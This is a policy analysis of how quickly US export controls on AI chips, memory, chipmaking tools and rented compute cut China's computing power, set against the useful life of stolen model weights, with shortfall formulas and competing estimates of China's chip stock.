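# How long new chip export controls take to reduce a rival's AI computing power, compared with how long stolen model weights stay useful

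## What chip controls restrict, and what it means for them to take effect

Export controls on AI chips are legal limits on the computing hardware that companies may sell, ship or rent out to customers in a rival country. The United States has applied them to China since October 2022. They are meant to make it harder for China to develop or run AI models at scale, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations. Most of these controls limit the chips that China can add. The chips that Chinese companies already own keep running, so the controls take time to affect China's total computing power. This delay matters most when a government wants a quick result, for instance after another state has stolen a leading AI model. A stolen model loses value as its makers and their competitors release better ones, so tighter controls would help against the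 thief only if they took effect while the model was still useful.

### From chip to working model

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for drawing images. Others, such as Google's TPUs, do little besides AI work. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them from the American company Nvidia. The computing power these chips supply is called compute.

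Developers use computing power to train AI models and to run them. In training, software runs huge amounts of text and other data through a model and gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers, called model weights, until its answers improve. Once training ends, the weights are most of what anyone needs to run the model. Running it, called inference, means using the weights to compute an answer to a question.

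Training a model can take far more chips than running a copy of it, which is called inference. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a copy, leaving aside the working space the model needs while it runs. A thief who copies the file needs chips only for inference. The number depends on how many copies the thief wants to run, and serving a whole country's companies and ministries takes many chips.

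### Four things a state can restrict

AI hardware goes through several stages before a developer can use it. A designer first creates the circuit, which takes a year or longer for a leading chip. A factory, or fab, then prints the circuit onto silicon wafers in hundreds of steps. A packaging plant cuts up the wafers and mounts each processor beside stacks of fast memory. Other firms build the packages into servers, which a data-centre operator installs, powers and connects. A state can interrupt this process at four points.

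Chipmaking tools are at the start of the supply chain, furthest from any working model. The most complex is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. A fab without one can still print fairly advanced circuits on an older type of machine by exposing the same layer several times. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, makes processors for Huawei this way, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A ban on new tools leaves installed ones in place but limits how many chips the country's fabs can make in later years and how good those chips can be.

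The controls also cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory that sit beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. Slow memory leaves a fast processor idle while it waits for data, so a chip firm that has processors but no HBM cannot finish a competitive product. The United States can restrict the Korean firms too, because its foreign direct product rule extends to goods that foreign factories make with American equipment. However, the HBM rule does not cover memory that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*. Buyers therefore still get the memory in every finished chip that the rules allow.

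The most familiar controls apply to finished chips. Regulators set a performance threshold and require a licence to export any chip above it. A ban stops new chips from arriving legally, but it does not affect domestic production or chips that customers have already bought.

Export controls can apply to rented computing, the step in the supply chain closest to the working model. A Chinese company can use chips in a Malaysian data centre over a network without importing them, which US rules call remote access. Cutting off that access can take away compute the company is already using, which a ban on tools, memory or chip sales cannot do.

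The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022 and tightened those rules in October 2023. It added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more tools in December 2024, then extended the controls in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The government later loosened some of these controls, approving sales of the stronger H200 in December 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, then replaced presumed refusal with case-by-case review for chips of that class in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In November 2026 BIS added a rule on rented computing.

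### Five moments that pass for "taking effect"

When people say that a control "took effect," they may mean any of five events, and the first and last can be years apart.

A control often starts to change buyers' behaviour when it is announced, because they hurry to buy before it takes effect. Sometimes they start well before the announcement. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, reports that Huawei stockpiled both processors and HBM before the controls on them began. A stockpile, meaning chips or components that a buyer acquired before a restriction and has not yet used up, delays the control's later effects.

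The legal effective date is the easiest to look up but may be the least informative. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing scheme that included the first US export control on model weights, was legally in effect for almost two years but bound hardly anyone. It took effect on publication in January 2025, but exporters had 120 days before they had to comply with most of it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's briefing, recounts that BIS said in May 2025, as that period ran out, that it would not enforce the rule, but did not withdraw most of the text, including the control on weights, until November 2026.

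The dates for the rule on rented computing are closer together. BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November, and it took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The last delivery of a controlled chip usually comes after the control takes legal effect. Regulators often let goods already in transit arrive, and they may keep granting some licences. Smuggling can continue indefinitely, so deliveries may fall sharply without ever stopping.

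The next stage is the first drop in new installations. It can lag behind deliveries because chips may sit unused until buildings, power and network equipment are ready. The figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, include chips that are not yet online. A country that assembles its own chips from stockpiled parts can delay the drop further. Even after installations fall, the total number installed can keep rising because new chips are still being added. Controls on shipments also do not normally require anyone to switch off chips already installed. For example, guidance from BIS (2026) on sales to Chinese-owned companies in any country exempted bona fide data-centre operators from having to halt their ongoing operations.

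Chip controls affect models last. A developer trains its next model on chips it installed months or years earlier, and a national shortage may not affect the country's best laboratory. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the Americans. This argument is persuasive for training, where a government may need only one large cluster. It is weaker for inference, because giving chips to one favoured laboratory leaves fewer for everyone else.

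### Counting compute, and what the usual unit misses

Deployed compute is the compute that operators have installed and are using, not chips on order, in a warehouse or in production. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute that developers use from the compute they own, and the two figures can differ a good deal for a country whose companies rent abroad. Effective compute adjusts the deployed amount for how fully the chips are used and how efficient the software and algorithms are. A country can therefore lose deployed compute without losing effective compute if its engineers improve their software fast enough.

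Chips differ too much for a simple headcount, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). The conversion divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the number format now common in AI work, by the H100's peak speed, and multiplies the result by the number of chips:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of the H100)

Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy because it rests on specifications on paper, and the H20 illustrates the problem. *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, from the hardware news site Wccftech, lists the H20's specifications. The figures below for the other two chips come from *NVIDIA H200 SXM* and *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, data pages from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis.

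| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 296 | 1,979 | 1,979 |
| Value in H100e | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 80 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 3.35 | 4.8 |

By the formula, a million H20s are worth about 150,000 H100e. That is a fair first estimate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck. Inference usually depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor (IFP, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, 2025). A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time, and in the simplest case the chip must read all the weights it holds for each piece. If it holds 70 gigabytes of weights, an H100 can read them all about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times. Shortly before mass production of the H20 began, Patel, Nishball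 and Xie (2023) estimated at SemiAnalysis that it was more than 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models. On such work a million H20s would match about 1.2 million H100s, eight times the formula's figure. The advantage shrinks when an operator answers many users at once, because each pass through the weights then serves all of them and arithmetic speed becomes the limit again.

Nvidia deliberately designed the H20 around the US export rule, which measured chips by total processing performance, or peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H20 scores 296 × 8 = 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which one band of the control begins, while the H100 scores 15,832. Nvidia cut the H20's processing speed but kept its memory bandwidth, which the rule did not count. BIS has since begun to count memory bandwidth too, at least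 in part. Its case-by-case review policy of January 2026 applies only to chips below set ceilings on both processing performance and memory bandwidth, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's briefing *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

Software problems make Huawei's chips less capable than their H100e figures suggest. According to IFP, the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C, which makes the Huawei chip worth roughly 0.76 H100e on paper. CFR reports that researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, found that the 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100. IFP adds that Huawei's software is prone to malfunction, especially in large clusters. H100e totals for China therefore overstate what its Huawei chips can do and understate what its H20s can do at inference, and there is no reason to expect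 the two errors to cancel out.

H100e can also be a misleading unit for measuring growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6 times. The larger figure uses a new index from Li's *Inference Performance Index* (2026), which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Nobody has comparable long-run figures for China in that index, so this report still uses H100e and notes the limitation whenever a question is about running a model rather than training one.

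### Two clocks

Suppose the United States discovers that China has stolen the weights of a leading American model and tightens chip export controls in response. Would the new controls reduce China's computing power while the weights are still useful?

This report compares the lag of a chip restriction with the useful life of stolen weights. The lag is the time from the restriction taking effect to a stated reduction in deployed or effective compute. The useful life ends when the thief could get an equally capable model some other way, or when the victim's newer model makes the stolen one unimportant. Any figure for the lag needs a baseline, because the reduction can be measured against China's earlier compute or against the compute it would have had without the restriction. A gap of the second kind, the counterfactual shortfall, appears much sooner.

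Whether a control takes effect while stolen weights are still useful depends on the kind of control and, just as much, on what China does with the model. Cutting off rented computing removes working chips within weeks or months if the operators comply, while a ban on chipmaking tools affects factory output years later. A small team using a few copies of the model to break into computer networks needs dozens of chips, and no restriction on national supply will leave a government without that many. Serving millions of users, or running thousands of copies to do research, takes a lot of inference, which even the weakened H20 chip handles well. Training a successor from the stolen weights requires high arithmetic speed in one place, which the H20 provides poorly and the chips Washington restricts most tightly provide best.

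## How a halted supply becomes a shortfall

A country's installed computing power grows when it adds new chips and shrinks when chips fail or go out of service. How quickly a ban on new chips affects that computing power depends on how fast the country was expanding it, how much of the chip supply the ban stops, and the baseline used for comparison.

### The stock and its two flows

Let K be the compute a country has installed, I the compute it installs each year, and d the retirement rate, the share of installed chips that leave service each year. The stock then changes by

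dK/dt = I − d × K

where dK/dt means the change in K per year (the d in it has nothing to do with the retirement rate).

If a country has 1 million H100 equivalents, installs another million over the next year and retires 9 percent of its original stock, it ends the year with 1.91 million. If an export control stops half of the new chips, the country ends the year with 1.41 million. That is 41 percent more computing power than it had when the control began, but 26 percent less than it would have had without the control. People sometimes disagree about whether chip controls work only because they use different baselines.

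Even a perfect ban reduces the country's stock of chips very slowly relative to its own past level. If no new chips arrive and 9 percent retire each year, the stock takes about 14 months to fall by a tenth, more than three years to fall by a quarter and 7.7 years to halve. The 9 percent rate is an illustrative assumption, but even at double that rate, the stock would take almost four years to halve.

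The second baseline is the compute the country would have had without the control. Suppose its stock would have grown at a steady rate g, and ignore retirements for the moment. Starting from K₀, the stock would have reached K₀e^(gt) after t years, so the additions would have come to K₀(e^(gt) − 1). A control that stops a share c of those additions removes c × K₀(e^(gt) − 1). Dividing the missing compute by what the country would have had gives

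shortfall after t years = c × (1 − e^(−gt))

For a stock that would double every year, g is about 0.69. Under a total ban, the shortfall reaches 25 percent after five months and 50 percent after a year, when the country has the same number of chips it began with instead of twice as many. The table gives the results for weaker controls on the same stock.

| Share of new supply stopped | Time to a 10% shortfall | Time to 25% | Time to 50% | Furthest the country can fall behind its expected path |
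|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 months | 5 months | 12 months | No limit |
| Three quarters | 2.5 months | 7 months | 19 months | 2 years |
| Half | 4 months | 12 months | Never | 1 year |
| A quarter | 9 months | Never | Never | 5 months |

Partial controls can create only a limited shortfall because the country still receives the rest of each year's growing supply. If a control stops a quarter of the additions, the shortfall approaches 25 percent but never reaches it.

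The last column shows the shortfall as time behind the expected path. Under a total ban, the country falls another year behind every year. Under a partial control, the delay never exceeds ln(1/(1 − c))/g years. Blocking a quarter of a rival's supply therefore puts the rival's total at most five months behind, however long the control lasts.

The faster a country's stock of computing power was growing before a ban, the sooner the shortfall appears. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If a country's stock were growing at that pace, a total ban would produce a 25 percent shortfall in just under four months and a 50 percent shortfall in nine. If the stock were growing by 50 percent a year, the same shortfalls would take eight and a half months and about 20 months.

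Chip retirements make little difference to these times. If both paths lose chips at the same rate, g in the formula becomes g + d, because the ban also blocks replacements for worn-out chips. At 9 percent retirement, the five months in the table become 4.4 and the twelve become 10.6. Assuming exponential growth also makes little difference. If the country had instead planned to add a fixed amount each year, equal to its starting stock, a total ban would take four months to cause a 25 percent shortfall and still take a year to cause a 50 percent one.

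### Delays before the gap opens

The formula starts counting when installations fall. A rule takes legal effect earlier than that, and several things can fill the time between.

A stockpile's size divided by monthly use gives the number of months it will last. A chip firm that has 600,000 stacks of memory and uses 50,000 a month can keep producing for a year. If the firm is doubling its output every year, the same stockpile lasts only nine months. Slow rule-making gives buyers time to stockpile. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND, notes that reports of a planned ban on memory exports emerged in July 2024 but the rule followed only in December.

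If the control is on components, manufacturing adds the next delay, because factories still finish the processors they have started and packaging plants still assemble them. Operators then have to install the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, but a ban can affect one sooner than that. Operators install the chips towards the end of construction, so a ban can leave a nearly finished building without chips. The relevant delay is the time between a chip's delivery and its first use, and a ban changes nothing until operators have used up any backlog of delivered chips.

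These periods can't simply be added together, because some overlap. For example, construction continues while a stockpile lasts. Training is the only period that always comes after the others.

A ban on chipmaking tools needs a different formula, because it tends to stop chip output from growing rather than stop output altogether. If yearly output stays where it was while it would otherwise have kept pace with a doubling stock, the shortfall becomes

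shortfall after t years = 1 − (1 + gt) × e^(−gt)

The shortfall reaches 25 percent after 17 months and 50 percent after 29, compared with five and twelve months under a total ban on chips. The 17 and 29 months are counted from when output stops growing, which may be years after the ban on machines, because factories first have to set up the ones they bought before it.

### One to two years for chips, 2030 for tools

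In 2025 a chip policy researcher informally estimated how long export controls on chips take to affect a rival's AI models. Buying and installing chips takes 6 to 12 months, and developing and training a model on them takes another 6 to 18. The total is 12 to 30 months, which the researcher rounded to one to two years, though the controls would affect the running of models sooner. By the same researcher's estimate, a 2025 ban on chipmaking tools would start to limit chip production in the late 2020s and AI models a year or two later, around 2030. Controls on memory and chip-design software would probably take longer than controls on chips but less time than controls on tools. The researcher based the estimate for tools on one precedent, the 2019 ban on selling EUV machines to China, which was visibly limiting the country's leading chipmaker by 2023.

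The researcher was answering a critic who had argued that chip policy hardly matters, whenever very powerful AI arrives. The critic reasoned that if it arrives within a few years, new policies will come too late, and if it arrives later, countries will benefit from using AI rather than from owning chips. The critic accepted the distinction between chips and chipmaking tools, and later added that export controls on chips would probably matter after all. But the critic still objected that if very powerful AI arrived in about 2029 or 2030, as some forecasters expected, events would already be under way by the time a tool ban had any effect. That objection seems right about tools, but it has little force against controls on finished chips, which on the same estimate would take effect by 2027.

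The formula can be used to test the estimate for chips. This example assumes a total ban, a chip stock that would otherwise have doubled every year, and a laboratory that trains on a fixed share of the country's chips. At the short end of the estimate, installations continue as planned for six months and then stop, and the laboratory trains its model over the next six months. The model is ready a year after the ban and has used about 16 percent less compute than it would have without the ban. At the long end, installations continue for 12 months and training takes another 18, so the model is ready two and a half years after the ban and has used 43 percent less compute.

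So the estimate is about right for when the first affected models appear, but those models would not be much weaker. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, losing 16 percent of training compute sets a developer's compute growth back about six weeks, and losing 43 percent sets it back about four months.

The estimate may also allow too much time for its first step, the wait for ordered chips to arrive, because that wait delays a shortfall only if the seller may still ship them. If a ban cancels outstanding orders, the only remaining delay is the time from delivery to operation. Running a model requires no new training, so a shortage of compute for that purpose matters as soon as it appears. A total ban would leave the country a quarter short of compute for running models after 11 months if installation takes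 six months, or after 17 months if it takes 12.

For controls on chipmaking tools, the outcome depends almost entirely on when factory output stops growing. If it stopped at the start of 2028, the 25 percent shortfall would come in mid-2029, and models trained on the smaller stock would follow around 2030. These dates agree with the estimate, but that agreement depends on 2028, which is only a plausible guess. A better date would require forecasts for actual factories.

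### Getting more out of the same chips

The effective compute of a fixed stock of chips can keep growing because software improves. If better methods halve the compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance, the country's effective compute doubles.

The newest estimate of the pace is 2.5 times a year, with a range from about 1.5 to 7.5. It comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, and combines four earlier measurements. Half the weight goes to a measurement of the cost of running models, and the other half is split between three measurements of training.

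If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, its continuous growth rate is 0.92, about ten times the assumed chip retirement rate of 0.09. A country that received no new chips would therefore still double its effective compute every ten months. Under a ban, its effective compute would fall only if more than about 60 percent of its chips left service each year. Chip controls alone can hardly make a rival less capable than it is today.

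Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency vary widely, though. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the older finding that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is roughly a threefold gain a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two to six times a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates from 3 to 60 times. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) is 10 times, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between 2 and 50.

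Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the computing power needed to match an existing capability falls. This measure best fits a country that is behind, because such a country can copy. It also gives the fastest rate of progress. The post forecasts a roughly 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI warns that estimates of this kind draw trend lines through a handful of models, and that the method has occasionally produced absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold reduction per year.

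More fundamentally, a frozen stock of chips may not get the full benefit of better algorithms, because some improvements save proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older design they replaced. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiment, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. The paper attributes most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to two improvements whose savings grow with scale. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may therefore come from developers using more compute every year, which a country under a total ban could not do.

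Tadepalli's paper includes this evidence and estimates the gains that do not depend on scale at only 0.09 a year. That happens to equal the retirement rate assumed above, so at that rate a frozen stock's effective compute would stay level. However, the experiments were small, and Epoch AI objects that the paper extrapolates their results across five orders of magnitude and does not test improvements in data, which may have contributed a great deal.

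*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by modeling the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete. In the model, if compute grows half as fast, that length also grows half as fast, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. This is plausible for a whole industry, but a single country that falls behind can still adopt methods found elsewhere. If China's stock of chips were frozen, its AI would probably improve faster than the model implies for as long as American methods leaked or were published.

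*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running models, as opposed to training them, by a factor of about three each year at a given level of performance. But part of that saving comes from switching to newer models that match an older model's score at lower cost. A thief who runs stolen weights unchanged gets only the savings from better serving software. To get more, the thief has to compress the model or train a smaller one from it, which takes work and some compute.

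### The same gains on the other side

Efficiency gains help countries with many chips as well as those with few. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same spending buys a better model. Developers with large budgets therefore gain too, and they usually reach new capabilities first.

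If one country has ten times the compute of another and both double their algorithmic efficiency, the ratio of their effective compute is still ten to one. Likewise, if China's algorithms improve equally with and without the control, its percentage shortfall in effective compute equals its percentage shortfall in chips, and the times in the table above do not change. Better algorithms let China do more than it did last year, but they do not by themselves replace the compute it failed to get.

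Some critics of export controls argue that a chip shortage speeds up invention by forcing Chinese engineers to be more efficient. RAND answers that if this were true, start-ups with little compute would lead the field, but the leaders are companies that have spent over $500 million on AI chips. That comparison is not decisive, because those companies also have more money and staff. There is a more direct reason to doubt the critics. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, so a chip shortage also slows the search for better methods. The essay acknowledges, however, that scarcity may encourage risky ideas that a richer laboratory would avoid.

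Copying others' methods does not clearly favour the side with less compute either, because the other side can copy back, especially from openly published models. The exception is training on a stronger model's answers, usually called distillation. Epoch AI guesses that this lets a developer get close to a leading model's abilities with several times less compute, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. Distillation reduces the compute needed much more for narrow skills than for broad ones. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train a small model with 7 billion weights, which scored 93 percent on a maths test where R1 scored 97. On graduate-level science questions, the small model scored 49 percent and R1 scored 72.

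A company can block customers who harvest its model's answers, but a thief who has the weights can generate as many answers as their chips allow. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that weights can reveal some of the methods used to make a model. Theft can thus raise the thief's efficiency just as the victim's government tightens its controls. If the stolen model made the thief's own training twice as efficient, it would cancel a 50 percent shortfall in computing power, or the effect of a full year of a total ban.

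More chips also stop helping once performance on a task reaches a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues cite reading handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s. Once a model is good enough for the thief's purpose, the victim's lead in chips no longer matters much there, although the number of chips still determines how many copies each side can run.

### Numbers the formula cannot supply

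The growth rate g is how fast the controlled country's stock would have grown without the controls, so no one can observe it. Analysts usually extend an earlier trend, but limited money or electricity, or weak demand, might have slowed growth anyway. If they assume the stock would have doubled in a year when it would have grown by only half, they will report a 50 percent shortfall after a year of a total ban, while the true figure will be 33 percent.

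The share c is just as uncertain, because it is the supply a country still lacks after finding substitutes. If a ban covers 80 percent of a country's chips and its buyers replace half of those through domestic production, smuggling or rented computing, c is 40 percent, and the shortfall cannot exceed 40 percent. Substitutes take time to develop, so c may start high and fall.

A shortfall can last longer than the control that caused it. If a total ban ends after one year and supply returns to the level originally expected, but the seller does not make up the lost deliveries, the number of missing chips stays the same while the expected stock keeps doubling each year. The shortfall is 50 percent when the ban ends, 25 percent a year later and 12.5 percent a year after that.

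Finally, K is a national total, and governments can decide who bears a shortage. A laboratory might use a tenth of the country's compute and expect that amount to double within a year, along with everyone else's. After a year of a total ban, the government could still give the laboratory all the compute it had expected by assigning it a fifth of the frozen stock, and its next model would show no effect of the ban. All other users together would then have 56 percent less compute than they had expected.

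## How much compute China has, and how long the chips last

The size and make-up of China's chip stock determine how much a new restriction could take away. No public register of these chips exists, so researchers estimate the stock from company filings, court cases, customs data and the work the chips do. Their recent totals range from about 1 million to 4.6 million H100e, and much of the difference comes from which chips they include.

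### A count by channel

*How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026), from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives the most detailed public count. It estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million, counting chips they bought, smuggled, made or rented.

| Channel | Median estimate (H100e) | Range | Main evidence |
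|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' filings and shipment data |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Court cases, press reports and a simulation |
| Made by Chinese firms | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Company reports |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Known data centres, tender documents and a simulation |

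Legal purchases are the easiest to count because the sellers are public companies, but they are also where H100e figures are most misleading. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips before the US government restricted them in April 2025, and those chips add only 224,000 H100e to the total. For answering one user at a time, the same H20s could match about 1.8 million H100s, which is more than the H100e value of all the other chips ChinaTalk counts inside China.

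Huawei made more than three quarters of the domestic compute, with roughly 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the stronger 910C. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, comes next with 470,000 chips, but they are weak and add only 70,500 H100e. These compute figures all use manufacturers' advertised speeds, which Huawei's chips often fail to reach in practice.

The estimate for rented chips is the least certain. ChinaTalk started with data centres that Chinese companies are known to use, the biggest of which is a ByteDance and Oracle site in Johor, Malaysia. It then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

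The low end of the overall range is almost exactly the sum of the four low estimates, and the high end is almost exactly the sum of the four high ones. The true total would be near either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction, so the range is wider than necessary if their errors are independent. But an error shared by several channels, such as a wrong conversion into H100e, could put the true total outside the range.

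### A check from the demand side

The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by a different writer, estimates China's compute from the work that Chinese AI has to do. It also arrives at 2.8 million H100e, and the two writers compared results only after they had finished.

Inference for chatbots, business customers, recommendation systems, video generation and surveillance needs a total of about 237,000 H100e running continuously. The writer assumes these chips are busy 55 percent of the time, which implies 431,000 H100e installed. Training needs another 128,000. The writer gets that figure by taking the computing hours DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raising them by half for likely underreporting, and extending the result to other laboratories. China would therefore need at least about 558,000 H100e to do this work. The writer also assumes that only 20 percent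 of China's whole fleet is in use at any moment, because many chips are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 20 percent gives a fleet of 2.8 million H100e.

The match with the first count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 20 percent is a judgement based on conversations and common estimates. At 10 percent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million. The calculation also seems to allow for idle chips twice, since the 558,000 already includes chips that stand idle at night or between training runs. On average, about 271,000 H100e are running, made up of the 237,000 for inference and 34,000 for training if its 298 million hours are spread over the year. Dividing 271,000 by 20 percent gives 1.4 million, half the published total.

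### Why other counts come out lower or higher

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a much lower estimate for China. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, or a little over 1 million H100e. Each of the top American cloud companies owned more than all Chinese companies combined.

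Most of the gap between Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates disappears when both count the same chips. Epoch AI's figure includes Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, but excludes smuggled chips, rented chips and those from smaller Chinese makers. ChinaTalk's numbers for legal purchases and Huawei chips add up to about 1.2 million. However, the two estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk took many of these numbers from Epoch AI.

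Adding the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought in by then raises China's share to about 9 percent. Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and domestic production, finds that about 10 percent of AI compute has ended up in China since 2022 and 72 percent in the United States. Customs records can include chips diverted from their official route, because the country where they arrive may still record them, so this higher share is roughly consistent with the smuggling estimate.

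Counting sites instead of chips gives China an even higher share. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) listed AI supercomputers and found 15 percent of their performance in China and 75 percent in the United States. But their list covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, so a few missing sites could change the shares. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who use Epoch AI data on such sites, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

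The highest recent total is IFP's October 2026 estimate that China had access to 4.6 million H100e and would have 8.8 million in 2027, according to a Russian news report, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). IFP and ChinaTalk both count all four channels, and both put rented compute at about 1 million H100e. For compute inside China, IFP's figures imply 3.6 million H100e and ChinaTalk's imply 1.8 million. Some of that difference must be growth, since ChinaTalk's figures mostly stop at the end of 2025. The rest probably comes from method, but the published totals do not show how much each contributes.

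Official Chinese statistics fall in between. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry put the country's AI compute at 2,185 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second) at the end of June 2026. That equals about 2.2 million H100s if the ministry measures 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese statistics of this kind usually do, or half as many if it measures 8-bit arithmetic.

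| Count | Result | Smuggled chips | Rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by owner, end of 2025 | Just over 5% of the world total | No | No |
| Epoch AI, by customs records, since 2022 | About 10% of the world total | Probably in part | No |
| ChinaTalk, by channel, 2026 | 2.8 million H100e | Yes | Yes |
| IFP, October 2026 | 4.6 million H100e | Yes | Yes |

### How many chips smugglers bring in

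Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimates the trade separately from the export side and the Chinese side. On the export side, the researchers listed indictments and press investigations that together cover almost 300,000 H100e. They discounted for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then assumed that about a quarter of all diversion becomes public, which gives a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of sellers by the volume each one handles and got 700,000.

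ChinaTalk's median is lower mainly because it assumes fewer of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. Its 2024 figure comes from the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), which estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China that year. ChinaTalk counted each of these as an H100. Epoch AI's conversion, which allows for the older A100s among them, gives about 103,000 H100e.

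A single disputed case can change these numbers a lot. Nvidia audited Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and could not find about 50,000 of the chips Megaspeed had bought. Epoch AI lists them as 111,000 H100e, more than a third of all the compute in its list of alleged diversions, although its model includes the possibility that none reached China. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the chips, and that Megaspeed denies smuggling. But it also cites an allegation that shipments worth at least $7.5 billion moved about 240,000 banned chips into China.

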